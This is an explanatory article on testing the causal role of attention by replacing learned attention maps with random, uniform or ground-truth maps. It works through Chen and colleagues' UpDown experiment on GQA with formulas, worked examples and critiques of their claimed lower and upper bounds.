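# Replacing learned attention with random and ground-truth attention to measure its causal role in reasoning models

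## What is attention in a reasoning model, and how can it be replaced?

Attention is a mechanism by which a neural network gives some parts of its input more weight than others. For each input, the network computes an attention map, which is a set of non-negative weights that sum to one. Each weight corresponds to one part of the input, such as a word in a sentence or an area of a photograph. Researchers often draw this map over the text or picture to explain why a model gave its answer. The drawing alone does not show whether the answer depended on the weights. A more direct test is to overwrite the weights and run the model again.

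In *Attention in Reasoning*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) ran this test on a model that answers questions about photographs. Its accuracy fell when they replaced the learned attention weights with random ones, and rose when they used weights built from annotations of the relevant objects. A "reasoning model" in their sense is a model for questions that take several steps to answer. Today the phrase usually means a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Both kinds use attention, but the test is easier to understand in the older kind, which is much simpler.

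### A question that takes several steps

In visual question answering, a system has to answer an ordinary-language question about an image. Chen and colleagues give the example "Is there a bag to the left of the girl that is wearing jeans?" Answering it requires finding the jeans, then the girl wearing them, and then looking to her left for a bag. For *AiR*, the conference paper that preceded the 2022 study, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2020) tracked the eyes of 20 people as they answered such questions. People who got this one right looked at the jeans, the girl and the bag. Those who got it wrong had fixed their gaze on a skirt, which was conspicuous but irrelevant.

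The question comes from GQA, a dataset of about 22 million questions on 113,000 photographs. Hudson and Manning (2019) generated the questions by computer from scene graphs. A scene graph is an annotation that lists the objects in a photograph, the box around each one, their attributes and the relations between them. Every question therefore comes with a small program for answering it. For "What color is the apple on the white table?" the program selects the tables, keeps the white one, moves to the apple on it and reads off the color.

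GQA has 127 types of operation. Chen and colleagues condensed them to eight (select, filter, query, verify, compare, relate, and, or) and used the scene graph to work out which boxes each operation needs. A box that a reasoning step refers to is called a region of interest. In the example of the girl in jeans, a select operation would pick out the jeans, and relate operations would add the girl and then the bag. From the program and the boxes, a researcher can specify where the attention weight should go for a given question.

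A model can answer many GQA questions without seeing the image. Hudson and Manning trained a blind baseline, which receives the question but not the image, and it answered 41.07% of the test questions correctly. They measured 49.74% for UpDown, the model in the 2022 test, and 89.3% for people. Much of the blind model's success comes from questions with only two possible answers. On open questions it scored 22.69%, against 34.83% for UpDown. So an experimenter who disrupts a model's use of the image should not expect accuracy to fall to near zero.

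### How UpDown computes an answer

*Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (Anderson, He and colleagues, 2017) introduced UpDown, which won that year's VQA Challenge. In UpDown, an object detector picks out areas of the image without regard to the question ("bottom-up" attention), and the model then weights those areas according to the question ("top-down" attention). The replacement test overwrites these weights.

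The detector, a network called Faster R-CNN, draws boxes (the region proposals) around likely objects. UpDown keeps the boxes that the detector can classify with enough confidence, up to 100 per image, although Anderson and colleagues found that taking the top 36 works almost as well. For each region $i$, the detector supplies a vector $v_i$ of 2,048 numbers that encodes the region's appearance. The rest of the model receives only these vectors, not the detector's labels ("girl", "bag"). The regions overlap and vary in size, so one box may hold the jeans, another the whole girl, and a third the girl together with the bag.

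Meanwhile a recurrent network processes the question word by word and turns it into a vector $q$ of 512 numbers. UpDown joins $q$ to each region's vector and computes a score for the region:

$$a_i = w_a^\top f_a([v_i, q])$$

Here $[v_i, q]$ is the two vectors laid end to end, $f_a$ is a non-linear layer, and $w_a$ is a learned vector that reduces the layer's output to a single number. All the non-linear layers in UpDown have the same form. For an input $x$, the layer computes

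$$f(x) = \tanh(Wx + b) \circ \sigma(W'x + b')$$

where $W$, $W'$, $b$ and $b'$ are learned, $\circ$ multiplies two vectors element by element, and $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range between 0 and 1, so that the second factor acts as a gate on the first.

The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into an attention map over the $K$ regions:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(a_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(a_j)}$$

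Exponentials are always positive, so every region keeps some weight, however small. A lead of one point in the score makes a region's weight about 2.7 times as large as its rival's. UpDown then uses the weights to average the region vectors:

$$\hat{v} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i v_i$$

The result is the same size as one region's vector. With 36 regions, about 74,000 numbers shrink to 2,048, and the rest of the model receives nothing else about the image.

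The last stage is a classifier. Teney, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering*, give its full specification:

$$h = f_q(q) \circ f_v(\hat{v}), \qquad \hat{s} = \sigma(W_o f_o(h))$$

The vector $h$ combines the question with the averaged image, and $\hat{s}$ holds one score for each candidate answer. The competition version had 3,129 candidates, each of which occurred more than eight times as an answer in the training data. The candidate with the highest score is the model's answer.

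The question shapes the attention map through $a_i$ and also goes directly to the classifier through $f_q(q)$. Overwriting the map blocks only the first route, so the model can still use whatever the question alone reveals about the answer. Overwriting also leaves the detector's regions in place, so a random map over UpDown's regions still puts its weight on boxes that probably contain objects. This harms the model much less than putting weight on arbitrary patches of the image.

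### What is different in a transformer

Most current language models, and most models that handle both text and images, are transformers. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the architecture for machine translation. A transformer holds one vector for each position in its input, where a position is typically a word or a fragment of a word. From each vector it computes three others: a query, a key and a value. With these packed into the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, attention is

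$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^\top$ compares every query with every key to give a score for each pair of positions. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the dimension of the keys, keeps the scores from growing with that dimension. The softmax turns each row of scores into an attention map, which weights the values. Up to this point, the process is the same as in UpDown, which also computes scores, applies a softmax and takes a weighted sum.

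A transformer computes many more attention maps than UpDown, which computes one per question. Each attention block in a transformer runs several attention computations, called heads, side by side, and the model stacks many layers. The original transformer had six encoder layers with one attention block each and six decoder layers with two each. With eight heads per block, that makes 144 heads, and each computes a separate map for every position. GPT-3, a larger language model from 2020, has 96 layers.

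A second difference, which matters more for the replacement test, is the residual connection that Vaswani and colleagues placed around every attention block. It adds the block's input $x$ to its output, so the next stage receives a normalized version of $x + \text{Attention}(x)$. The connection was meant to make training easier. *Machine Learning* (2025) explains that residual connections keep the training signal from vanishing, as gates did in recurrent networks. But the connection also carries $x$ past the attention block regardless of the attention map. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running sum across layers the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and information in it persists until a later layer removes it.

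If an experimenter scrambles the attention map of one head in one layer of a transformer, the other heads in that layer still produce their outputs, and the residual stream still holds everything that earlier layers added to it. If accuracy doesn't change, the head's map may have been unimportant, or another head may have supplied the same information. UpDown has no alternative route for image information, because its classifier receives all of it through one weighted sum.

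Elhage and colleagues also make it clear why a map is something that one can replace at all. They write the output of a head as

$$h(x) = (A \otimes W_O W_V) \cdot x$$

where $A$ is the attention map (one row for each position) and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices. $A$ determines which positions the information comes from. The product $W_O W_V$ determines what the head reads at those positions and how it writes the result into the stream. The two parts are separable, so an experimenter can swap $A$ and keep $W_O W_V$ as training left it.

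Replacing an attention map changes the input to later layers, so their maps change too. The experimenter must either allow this or hold those maps fixed. In a model that writes text from left to right, the new map must also give zero weight to later positions, since the model's own maps never use words that come after the current one.

### Replacement as an intervention

Replacement after training is an intervention, in the sense the word has in the study of causes: the experimenter sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the rest of the mechanism as it was. In UpDown this means running the detector and the question network as usual, discarding the map $\alpha$ that the model computes, and putting another map $\alpha'$ in its place. The weighted sum becomes $\hat{v}' = \sum_i \alpha'_i v_i$, and the classifier processes it with all its trained weights unchanged. (Training a model from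 the start with a fixed or given map is a different experiment, because the other weights then adapt to the map.)

The experimenter can choose $\alpha'$ in several ways. Random attention is a map drawn at random, independently of the question and the image. Uniform attention gives every region the same weight, about 0.028 if there are 36 regions. Ground-truth attention, also called oracle attention, uses annotations to put the weight on the regions needed to answer the question.

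Chen and colleagues also used an easier method, which leaves the model unchanged and checks whether it does better on questions where its attention map falls on the right regions. They scored each map by how many standard deviations the weight inside the boxes of interest was above the map's average, then correlated that score with the score the model gave the correct answer. For UpDown with its usual attention over regions, the correlation ranged from −0.02 on filter operations to 0.33 on query operations.

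Those correlations are weak and uneven, but even strong ones would not have established a cause. The same fact about a question can improve both the attention map and the answer. If the bag is large and well lit, the model will find it easy both to weight and to recognize, so an accurate map and a correct answer will occur together even if the classifier makes little use of the weights.

A common cause can also make accurate attention coincide with poor performance. Of the eight operations, "query" had the most accurate maps (an average score of 3.24) and the worst performance (0.29), whereas "or" had maps of middling accuracy (1.86) and the best performance (0.81). This isn't good evidence that accurate attention does harm, because "or" belongs to yes-or-no questions, while "query" belongs to open questions, where the model must name a color or a material. Chen and colleagues suspect that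 the model is poor at recognizing such attributes.

Comparisons between models have the same weakness. Hudson and Manning measured the share of attention on the relevant region and found 78.47% for UpDown and 82.24% for MAC, a model that works through a question in several rounds of attention. MAC was also more accurate, at 54.06% against 49.74%. Its better attention may be part of the reason, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

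Replacement avoids this problem because each question serves as its own control. The photograph, question, region vectors and trained weights are the same in both runs, so if the answer changes, the change of attention map caused it. A random map is also chosen without regard to how easy the question is, just as a coin toss assigns patients to the arms of a drug trial without regard to their health.

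### An example with three regions

A small calculation shows what the intervention does to a single answer. Take an image with three regions and a question whose right answer is "yes". Define the margin as the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", so that the model is right whenever the margin is positive. Assume that a region with all the weight on it would produce a margin of +3 if it is the first region (the bag, say) and −1 if it is either of the other two. Assume also that the contributions add up in proportion to the weights. In UpDown they do not quite do so, since the averaged vector passes through non-linear layers, but the simplification keeps the arithmetic visible. The margin is then

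$$m = 3\alpha_1 - \alpha_2 - \alpha_3$$

| Attention map | Weights | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.8 | right |
| Uniform | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.33 | right |
| All weight on the first region | 1, 0, 0 | 3 | right |
| One random draw | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | −0.6 | wrong |

The attention map has a causal effect here, since changing it can lower the margin from 3 to below zero. Accuracy reflects only part of that effect. Replacing learned attention with uniform attention removes more than four fifths of the margin, but the model still answers correctly. Perfect attention adds 1.2 to the margin but doesn't change accuracy, because the answer was already right.

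Because the weights sum to one, the margin simplifies to $m = 4\alpha_1 - 1$, and the model is right exactly when the first region has more than a quarter of the weight. Uniform attention always gives that region a third, so it would score 100% on this question. If the experimenter instead draws maps at random, with every possible map equally likely, the first region still gets a third of the weight on average, and the average margin is still 0.33. But the region gets more than a quarter in only 9/16 of draws, so random attention would score about 56%.

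## What did the original experiment do and find?

In section 4.7 of their 2022 article, Chen and colleagues ran the replacement test on a trained UpDown model. Accuracy fell by 7.39% with random maps and rose by 8.00% with ground-truth maps. They describe the first result as a lower bound on the model's performance and the second as an upper bound, and conclude that attention has a "significant role" in visual reasoning.

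Chen and colleagues describe the experiment in one paragraph and had not included it in their 2020 conference paper. The fall in accuracy with random maps means that some of UpDown's correct answers depended on where the attention weight went. The rise with ground-truth maps means that UpDown got some questions wrong that its classifier could have answered with a better map. How much more we can conclude from the two results depends on how Chen and colleagues made the substitute maps. They describe the ground-truth maps in some detail but the random ones in a single phrase.

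### From a question to a ground-truth map

Chen and colleagues start from the program that comes with every GQA question and rewrite each step as a triplet of operation, attribute and category. "Filter size table" becomes ⟨filter, large/small, table⟩, and a step that checks whether two objects differ in color becomes ⟨compare, color, category A and category B⟩.

Each triplet then selects regions of interest from the scene graph, according to these rules:

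| Operation | Regions of interest |
|---|---|
| select | every object of the named category in the image |
| filter | the previous step's objects that have the named attribute |
| query, verify | the previous step's objects that belong to the named category |
| relate | the previous step's objects, plus objects of a second named category |
| compare, and, or | all objects from the earlier steps that the operation combines |

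For "What color is the table the vase is below?", the select step picks out the vase, the relate step adds the table, and the query step narrows the selection to the table alone.

UpDown can only put weight on the region proposals that its detector supplies, and these rarely coincide with the annotated boxes. Chen and colleagues therefore measure how well each proposal fits each region of interest. Their measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. If $P_i$ is a proposal and $R_1, \dots, R_n$ are the regions of interest, the ground-truth weight is

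$$\alpha_i = \frac{\sum_{r} \text{IoU}(P_i, R_r)}{\sum_{j}\sum_{r} \text{IoU}(P_j, R_r)}$$

Suppose the only region of interest is a square of 100 by 100 pixels, and the detector supplies four proposals. The first fits the square exactly (IoU 1). The second is the same size but sits 50 pixels to the right (IoU 1/3). The third is a square of 200 by 200 pixels that contains the first (IoU 1/4), and the fourth is elsewhere in the image (IoU 0). Their weights are 0.63, 0.21, 0.16 and 0. More than a third of the weight goes to boxes that fit loosely. The box that misses the object gets a weight of exactly 0, which a softmax never produces.

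The formula also gives more weight to objects that many proposals overlap. For example, if a question concerns a table and a vase, and ten proposals each overlap the table with an IoU of 0.25 while one proposal fits the vase exactly, the table gets 2.5 times as much weight as the vase.

Some questions mention an object that isn't in the photograph, such as "Is there a red bottle on top of the table" when there is no bottle. The missing object has no box, so Chen and colleagues substitute objects that tend to appear with it. They count how often each pair of categories occurs together in the training images, rank the objects in the scene by how often they occur with the missing category, and take the top 20 as regions of interest. This is sensible because you have to look around to confirm that something is absent, but it makes the map much broader than it would be for an object that is present.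 The rule would select every annotated object in an image with 20 or fewer.

The procedure yields a separate map for each reasoning step, but UpDown uses only one map per question, and Chen and colleagues do not explain how they merged the maps for the replacement test. For the question about the bag to the left of the girl in jeans, a literal reading of the rules makes the regions of interest the jeans at the first step, the jeans and the girl at the second, and all three objects at the third. Under the simplifying assumption that one proposal fits each object and overlaps nothing else, averaging the three maps gives the jeans a weight of 0.61, the girl 0.28 and the bag 0.11. The last map alone gives each of them a third. The answer depends on the bag, which would get three times as much weight from the last map as from the average. Averaging seems more likely, because Chen and colleagues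 average maps over steps in their own model, but they don't confirm it.

### What the article leaves out

Section 4.7 omits several other details needed to repeat the test. Chen and colleagues do not state which set of questions they used, how they turned random numbers into attention maps, how many random maps they drew for each question, or how much accuracy varied between draws. They give no error bars or results by question type, and they do not specify whether 7.39% and 8.00% are percentage points or relative changes.

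The reported changes are probably in percentage points. In the supplement to the 2020 paper, Chen and colleagues describe a rise from 51.31 to 53.46 as an improvement of "more than 2%", which fits the difference in points (2.15) but would be an odd way to describe the relative change (4.2%). If UpDown started at 51.31%, its accuracy on one of GQA's test sets, changes in points would take it to 43.92% with random attention and 59.31% with ground-truth attention. Relative changes would take it to 47.52% and 55.41%.

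The starting accuracy is uncertain because it depends on which set of questions was used. UpDown scored 51.31% on test-dev, GQA's later development set, but Chen and colleagues may well have run the replacement test on questions from the validation set. Ground-truth maps require scene graphs, and they had scene graphs for the validation images because they used them to choose photographs for their eye-tracking study.

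Validation and test-dev scores differ by more than either gap. AiR-M, a version of UpDown that Chen and colleagues trained with attention labels, scored 62.57% on the validation set and 53.46% on test-dev. Stanford, which hosts GQA, recommends test-dev on the dataset's download page and warns that object features can produce "false" scores on the validation set, because the detector was trained on some of the same photographs. A detector probably encodes objects unusually well in photographs it was trained on. If the replacement test used such photographs, the gain from putting weight on the right object may be larger than it would be on new ones.

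Chen and colleagues write only that they sampled the random maps "following a uniform distribution". At least three procedures fit this phrase, and a drop in accuracy would mean something different under each. They could have drawn a number between 0 and 1 for each of the 36 regions and divided each number by the total. The largest weight would then average about 0.054, only twice what uniform attention gives every region, and the weighted sum would stay close to a plain average of the image. They could instead have drawn from all possible maps with equal probability, and the largest weight would then average about 0.116. Or they could have drawn numbers between 0 and 1 and skipped the division. The weights would then add up to about 18 instead of 1, and the classifier would receive a far larger image vector than it did in training.

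The absence of error bars is less worrying, at least for the direction of the results, because gaps of 7 and 8 points are too large to be sampling noise. Even with the eye-tracking set's 1,422 questions, a small sample by GQA's standards, the standard error of a difference between two accuracies near 50% would be under 2 points, and it would usually be smaller when both accuracies are measured on the same questions.

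The lack of a breakdown by question type is a bigger problem. The overall drop of 7.39 points could reflect a modest drop on every kind of question or a steep one on a few. If half the questions were open-ended and accuracy fell only on those, it would have fallen by nearly 15 points on them. The model could still have answered the yes-or-no questions as well as before, perhaps without using the image much.

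### How well do accurate maps predict correct answers?

Chen and colleagues call the score behind UpDown's weak correlations AiR-E. It is the attention inside a box relative to the map's average, in standard deviations. For a map $A$ over the pixels of an image, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and an annotated box $B$ that contains $|B|$ pixels, it is

$$\text{AiR-E}(B) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} \frac{A(x) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

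When any one of several objects would do, as in a select step, Chen and colleagues keep the highest score. For relate, compare and "and" steps, which need more than one group of objects, they average the groups' scores. For example, on the question "Is the car different in color than the lamp?", gaze maps from people who answered correctly scored 5.94 and 5.29 on the two objects, which averages to 5.62 for the comparison. Gaze maps from people who answered wrongly scored 1.90 on the comparison.

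On all eight operations, people who answered correctly also had higher average scores than people who answered wrongly (for example, 4.17 against 2.03 on query). The relation is weaker in models. In the 2020 supplement, Chen and colleagues give correlations for two more models, MFB and MUTAN, which differ from UpDown mainly in how they combine the question with the image. The table lists these with the figures for UpDown and for people. Each number is the correlation between AiR-E and performance, which for people is the share who answer correctly.

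| Operation | UpDown | MFB | MUTAN | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| and | 0.167 | 0.103 | 0.142 | 0.205 |
| compare | 0.217 | −0.096 | −0.027 | 0.329 |
| filter | −0.022 | 0.131 | 0.130 | 0.051 |
| or | 0.059 | 0.244 | 0.205 | 0.176 |
| query | 0.331 | 0.370 | 0.369 | 0.282 |
| relate | 0.058 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.210 |
| select | 0.003 | 0.041 | 0.018 | 0.134 |
| verify | 0.121 | 0.182 | 0.229 | 0.270 |

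These correlations don't support Chen and colleagues' statement, at the end of section 4.7, that attention accuracy "strongly correlates" with performance in general. The largest, 0.370, corresponds to about 14% of the variation in performance, and most correspond to less than 5%. They also depend on the model. On compare operations, accurate attention goes with better performance in UpDown but not in the other two models. Only query operations show a correlation above 0.3 in all three models, which makes some sense, because the model has to read a color or a material off one particular object.

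Chen and colleagues also tested a version of UpDown that attends to a grid of image locations instead of detected objects. Its attention maps were barely better than chance at finding the regions of interest. On relate operations, for example, its AiR-E was 0.31, compared with 2.24 for the usual version. Yet its performance on those operations was only somewhat lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.48, and on "or" operations it was slightly higher. The two versions also receive different image features, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of attention. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's performance closely follows the accuracy of its attention.

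The correlations can be weak even though replacing the attention maps has a substantial effect. Apart from differences in question difficulty, the model uses learned maps for every question, and these may not vary enough in quality to make much difference. Replacement changes the maps far more than the model's ordinary errors do.

### Right answers with wrong attention

Chen and colleagues then examined cases in which the attention was reasonable but the answer was wrong, or the reverse. They took these cases from AiR-M and AiR-C, two versions of UpDown that they had trained with attention labels and that have relatively accurate attention maps. They counted attention as wrong when its AiR-E score was below 1 and as reasonable when the score was above 2.5.

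They offer three reasons why a model can be right with the wrong attention. It may have learned which answers are common. For instance, paper bowls are rare, so a model can guess a bowl's material without attending to it. It may also attend to a wrong object that gives the same answer. In one example, the question is whether a boy is wearing glasses, and the model attends to other boys who aren't wearing any. Or the features of the right object may affect the answer even when the object gets little attention. In a photograph of brightly colored boxes in front of a shelf, the model attends to the boxes but correctly answers a question about the shelf. This is plausible in UpDown because its proposals overlap and each keeps some weight.

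Chen and colleagues give two reasons why a model may answer wrongly even when its attention is reasonable. It may attend to one relevant object and miss another. On a question about some people with a bag and a van, AiR-M attended to the people but not the van, AiR-C attended to the van but not the people, and both answered wrongly. Or it may attend to the right object but fail to recognize it, as happened with a policeman.

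These cases help explain why the gaps in the replacement test are not larger. With a random map, a model can still guess from the question, find the answer on another object or pick up features from weakly weighted regions, so such questions contribute little to the random gap. Ground-truth attention could correct the error about the people and the van by giving weight to both. It would not correct the error about the policeman, because the region vector and the classifier would not change. Chen and colleagues present the cases as examples and do not count them, so it is unclear how many of UpDown's errors are of each kind.

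### Comparison with training on attention labels

The oracle gap suggests that UpDown would answer more questions correctly if it had better maps. Annotations are not normally available for a new photograph, so the model would have to learn to produce the better maps itself. AiR-M is an attempt to train it to do so. Chen and colleagues replaced UpDown's attention layer with a small recurrent network that predicts, for each reasoning step $t$, both the operation and an attention map. The classifier then uses the average of the maps. Training minimizes

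$$L = L_{ans} + \theta \sum_t L_{\alpha_t} + \phi \sum_t L_{r_t}$$

where $L_{ans}$ measures the error in the answer, $L_{\alpha_t}$ the distance between the predicted map and the ground-truth map for that step, and $L_{r_t}$ the error in the predicted operation. The coefficients $\theta$ and $\phi$ set how much the last two terms count. According to the 2020 supplement, Chen and colleagues lowered $\theta$ from 1 to 0 in the course of training, so that the attention labels guided the model early on and then faded out. At test time the model receives no labels.

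AiR-M raised test-dev accuracy from 51.31% to 53.46%. This gain of 2.15 points is about 27% of an 8.00-point oracle gap, but that fraction is unreliable because the oracle gap may come from a different set of questions. If the 8.00% were a relative change from 51.31%, the gain would be about half of the gap.

The gain also can't be attributed to better maps alone, because AiR-M's other weights adapt to the new maps during training and the model also learns from labels for the operations. Chen and colleagues tested the two kinds of labels separately. Accuracy was 51.31% with neither, 50.33% with only attention labels, and 50.01% with only operation labels. Accuracy improved only when the model was trained on both. Teaching the model where to look therefore produced, by itself, none of the improvement that the oracle gap might suggest.

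Chen and colleagues also compared AiR-M with three earlier methods for training attention in UpDown. HAN uses labels that imitate human attention, PAAN uses adversarial learning, and ASM uses objects mined from text descriptions. In the table, AiR-E is a simple average over the eight operations.

| Training of attention | Average AiR-E | Accuracy on test-dev |
|---|---|---|
| PAAN | 1.34 | 48.03% |
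| HAN | 0.74 | 49.96% |
| none | 2.23 | 51.31% |
| ASM | 1.77 | 52.96% |
| AiR-M | 2.82 | 53.46% |

AiR-M has the most accurate maps and the most correct answers, while HAN and PAAN do worse than ordinary training on both measures. ASM is an exception to this pattern, because its maps match the regions of interest less well than those of the model with no attention training, yet it answers 1.65 percentage points more of the questions correctly. (Elsewhere in the article, Chen and colleagues report lower AiR-E scores for ordinary UpDown, averaging 1.88, and do not explain the difference. ASM also scores below that average.) A possible explanation is that ASM's classifier was trained together with its maps and learned to use them, whereas the classifier in the replacement test had finished training before it received any ground-truth maps.

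## Is accuracy with random attention a true lower bound?

Chen and colleagues treat UpDown's accuracy with random maps as a lower bound on its performance. It isn't a true lower bound, because a different attention map could reduce accuracy further. Similarly, a student who has learned the wrong facts can get 0% on a multiple-choice exam where guessing among four options would give about 25%.

To state the condition exactly, let $c_n(\alpha)$ be 1 if the trained model answers question $n$ correctly with attention map $\alpha$, and 0 if it does not. With $N$ questions and all trained weights fixed, the true lower bound is

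$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \min_{\alpha}\, c_n(\alpha)$$

where the minimum runs over every possible map. $L$ is the share of questions that the model gets right whatever map it receives. Accuracy with random attention is instead

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{\alpha \sim D}\,[c_n(\alpha)]$$

where $D$ is the distribution from which the experimenter draws the maps. An average can't be smaller than the minimum, so $R$ is at least as large as $L$. The two are equal only if, on every question, practically every random map does as badly as the worst one.

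In the earlier example with three regions, the margin was $4\alpha_1 - 1$. A map with all its weight on the second region gives a margin of −1, so the model answers wrongly and the question contributes 0 to $L$. Yet random attention scores about 56% on the same question if all maps are equally likely. If an experimenter drew five random maps and counted the question as right only when the model answered correctly with all five, the score would drop to about 6%.

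Chen and colleagues do not report a search for the worst maps. Such a search could start with the 36 maps that put all the weight on one region. Because UpDown's later layers are non-linear, the worst map might spread its weight over several regions, but the single-region maps would probably expose many failures that random draws miss.

Random attention isn't guaranteed to do worse than learned attention either. Suppose the model in the example had learned the weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Its margin would be −0.2, below the 0.33 that uniform attention gives, and it would answer wrongly where random maps are right more than half the time. A model that often attends to a conspicuous but irrelevant object could do worse than it would with random maps on many questions, and in some graph networks (models that pass information between linked nodes) learned attention lowers accuracy. Learned attention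 helps UpDown overall, since its accuracy fell when Chen and colleagues removed the learned maps.

### How random maps differ

$R$ also depends on $D$, and "random attention" can refer to very different distributions. A useful way to compare them is the effective number of regions that a map attends to:

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i \alpha_i^2}$$

A map that divides its weight equally among $n$ regions has an effective number of $n$. For UpDown, which has 36 regions, the measure ranges from 1, when one region has all the weight, to 36, when all regions share it equally.

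Most random maps start with a positive random number $x_i$ for each region, which the experimenter divides by the total. Substituting $\alpha_i = x_i / \sum_j x_j$ gives $K_{\text{eff}} = (\sum_i x_i)^2 / \sum_i x_i^2$. When there are many regions, each sum is close to $K$ times its average, so

$$K_{\text{eff}} \approx K\,\frac{(\mathbb{E}[x])^2}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]}$$

Numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have a mean of 1/2 and a mean square of 1/3. The squared mean divided by the mean square is 3/4, which gives 27 effective regions out of 36.

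An experimenter might instead draw a score $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 for each region and put the scores through a softmax, as UpDown does with its own scores. Then $x = e^u$, with mean $e - 1 \approx 1.718$ and mean square $(e^2-1)/2 \approx 3.195$. The ratio of the squared mean to the mean square is 0.92, and the effective number is about 33. The map is nearly even because the scores differ by at most 1, so no region can have more than $e \approx 2.7$ times the weight of another.

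To make every possible map equally likely, the experimenter draws each $x_i$ from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and mean square 2. The approximation then gives 18. For this distribution, the exact average of the sum of squared weights is $2/(K+1)$, whose inverse is 18.5.

The table compares these maps with uniform attention and with a map that puts all its weight on one randomly chosen region. The third column shows how far the averaged image vector typically lies from a plain average of all regions, as a percentage of the distance for a single random region. These percentages follow from the effective numbers and hold for any set of region vectors, because each region is equally likely to receive any given weight. The last column covers the earlier question with three regions.

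| Substitute map | Effective regions, out of 36 | Distance from plain average | Accuracy on the three-region question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform attention | 36 | 0% | 100% |
| Softmax of scores between 0 and 1 | 33 | 5% | 84% |
| Numbers between 0 and 1, divided by their total | 27 | 10% | 67% |
| Every possible map equally likely | 18.5 | 16% | 56% |
| All weight on one random region | 1 | 100% | 33% |

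All five maps give the relevant region the same average weight and produce the same average margin of 0.33, but their accuracies range from 33% to 100%. A "lower bound" from this procedure would therefore depend heavily on a choice that Chen and colleagues leave open.

More concentrated maps are sometimes less harmful. If the two irrelevant regions each contributed −2 to the margin instead of −1, the model would need more than 40% of the weight on the first region to succeed. Uniform attention would then always fail. Maps drawn with equal probability would succeed 36% of the time, and attention to a single random region would succeed 33% of the time.

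The softmax of uniform scores and the normalized uniform draws both come close to average pooling, in which the model averages all its region vectors. Average pooling dilutes the relevant region but doesn't remove it. UpDown's proposals also overlap, so several boxes can contain the same object. If five of the 36 boxes contain the bag, they together get about 14% of the total weight, which may be enough for the classifier to recognize the bag.

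A plain average over an image can preserve much of its useful information. On VQA v2, an older set of questions about photographs, Anderson and colleagues trained a version of their model on one average over the whole image, and it scored 56.3%. A version with attention over a 7-by-7 grid scored 59.4%. Each classifier was trained on the kind of input it received, so the comparison doesn't predict how UpDown's classifier would handle an unfamiliar average. If Chen and colleagues used one of the two nearly even distributions, their 7.39% fall mostly measures the accuracy lost by replacing learned attention with average pooling. It would then be weak evidence of what happens when the model attends to the wrong place.

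### Maps that keep part of the learned attention

A nearly even random map puts the weight in different places than a concentrated learned map does, and it also spreads the weight more thinly. Either change could cause a drop in accuracy. Other substitute maps can separate the two effects.

An experimenter can randomly shuffle the learned weights among the regions of the same image without changing their sizes. This keeps the concentration fixed and tests whether it matters which regions get the large weights. In the three-region example, when the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 are shuffled, the model is right a third of the time, because only the 0.7 is large enough for it to answer correctly. Shuffling the poor map of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 raises accuracy from 0% to 67%.

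Entropy-matched random attention tests the same thing without reusing the learned weights. The entropy of a map is $-\sum_i \alpha_i \ln \alpha_i$, which is 0 when one region has all the weight and about 3.58 when 36 regions share it equally. The experimenter draws random scores and multiplies them by a constant before the softmax, adjusting the constant until the entropy equals that of the learned map. This fixes the overall concentration but not the individual weights, so shuffling is the tighter control. (Some tests on current models use Gaussian noise matched to learned attention instead.)

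*Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) examines multimodal models that do some of their reasoning in hidden vectors instead of words. Transplanting the attention from that hidden stage had a causal effect on the models, but it was not reliably better than equally concentrated attention to random locations. Without that comparison, readers could have taken the effect as evidence that the models were attending to the right places.

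Another possible replacement is the model's attention map for a different question about the same photograph. It keeps the typical concentration of learned attention and any general preference for large or conspicuous objects. It loses only the fit to the question, so using it tests whether the model needs attention suited to the question being asked. The photograph has to be the same because the seventh region in one image doesn't correspond to the seventh region in another.

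Borrowed maps probably reduce accuracy less than shuffled ones, since different questions about an image often concern the same few objects. Chen and colleagues compared maps of where people looked for different questions about the same photograph, and found a rank correlation of 0.71 across 299 photographs. The correlation fell from 0.68 in the first second of viewing to 0.44 in the third, as people turned to the objects their own question required. Chen and colleagues did not run the same comparison on UpDown's maps.

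### Why accuracy stays well above zero

With random attention, UpDown may still have answered roughly 44% of questions correctly. Much of that success probably comes from language bias, since a model can learn which answers usually go with which questions.

Hudson and Manning tested several baselines on GQA. Always giving the most common answer for the kind of question and object (the usual color of apples, for example) scored 31.31%. Their blind baseline, which saw only the question, scored about ten points higher, at 41.07%, because it had learned from the full wording of the questions. A model that saw only the image scored 17.82%.

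They had already tried to make guessing less rewarding. They cut the 22 million questions to a balanced set of 1.7 million and evened out the distribution of answers to each kind of question, which raised the entropy of the answers by 72%. But they deliberately kept the answers' ranking from most to least common, so that the dataset would still reflect real-world tendencies. They also defend guessing as a legitimate strategy when a person or machine has no other information.

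Seeing the image helps much more with some types of question than with others. The table compares the blind baseline with Hudson and Manning's own copy of UpDown.

| Type of question | Blind baseline | UpDown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| query (open questions) | 22.69% | 34.83% | +12.14 |
| choose (between two named options) | 57.15% | 66.56% | +9.41 |
| verify (yes or no) | 65.78% | 71.45% | +5.67 |
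| logical (combines two conditions) | 61.73% | 64.03% | +2.30 |
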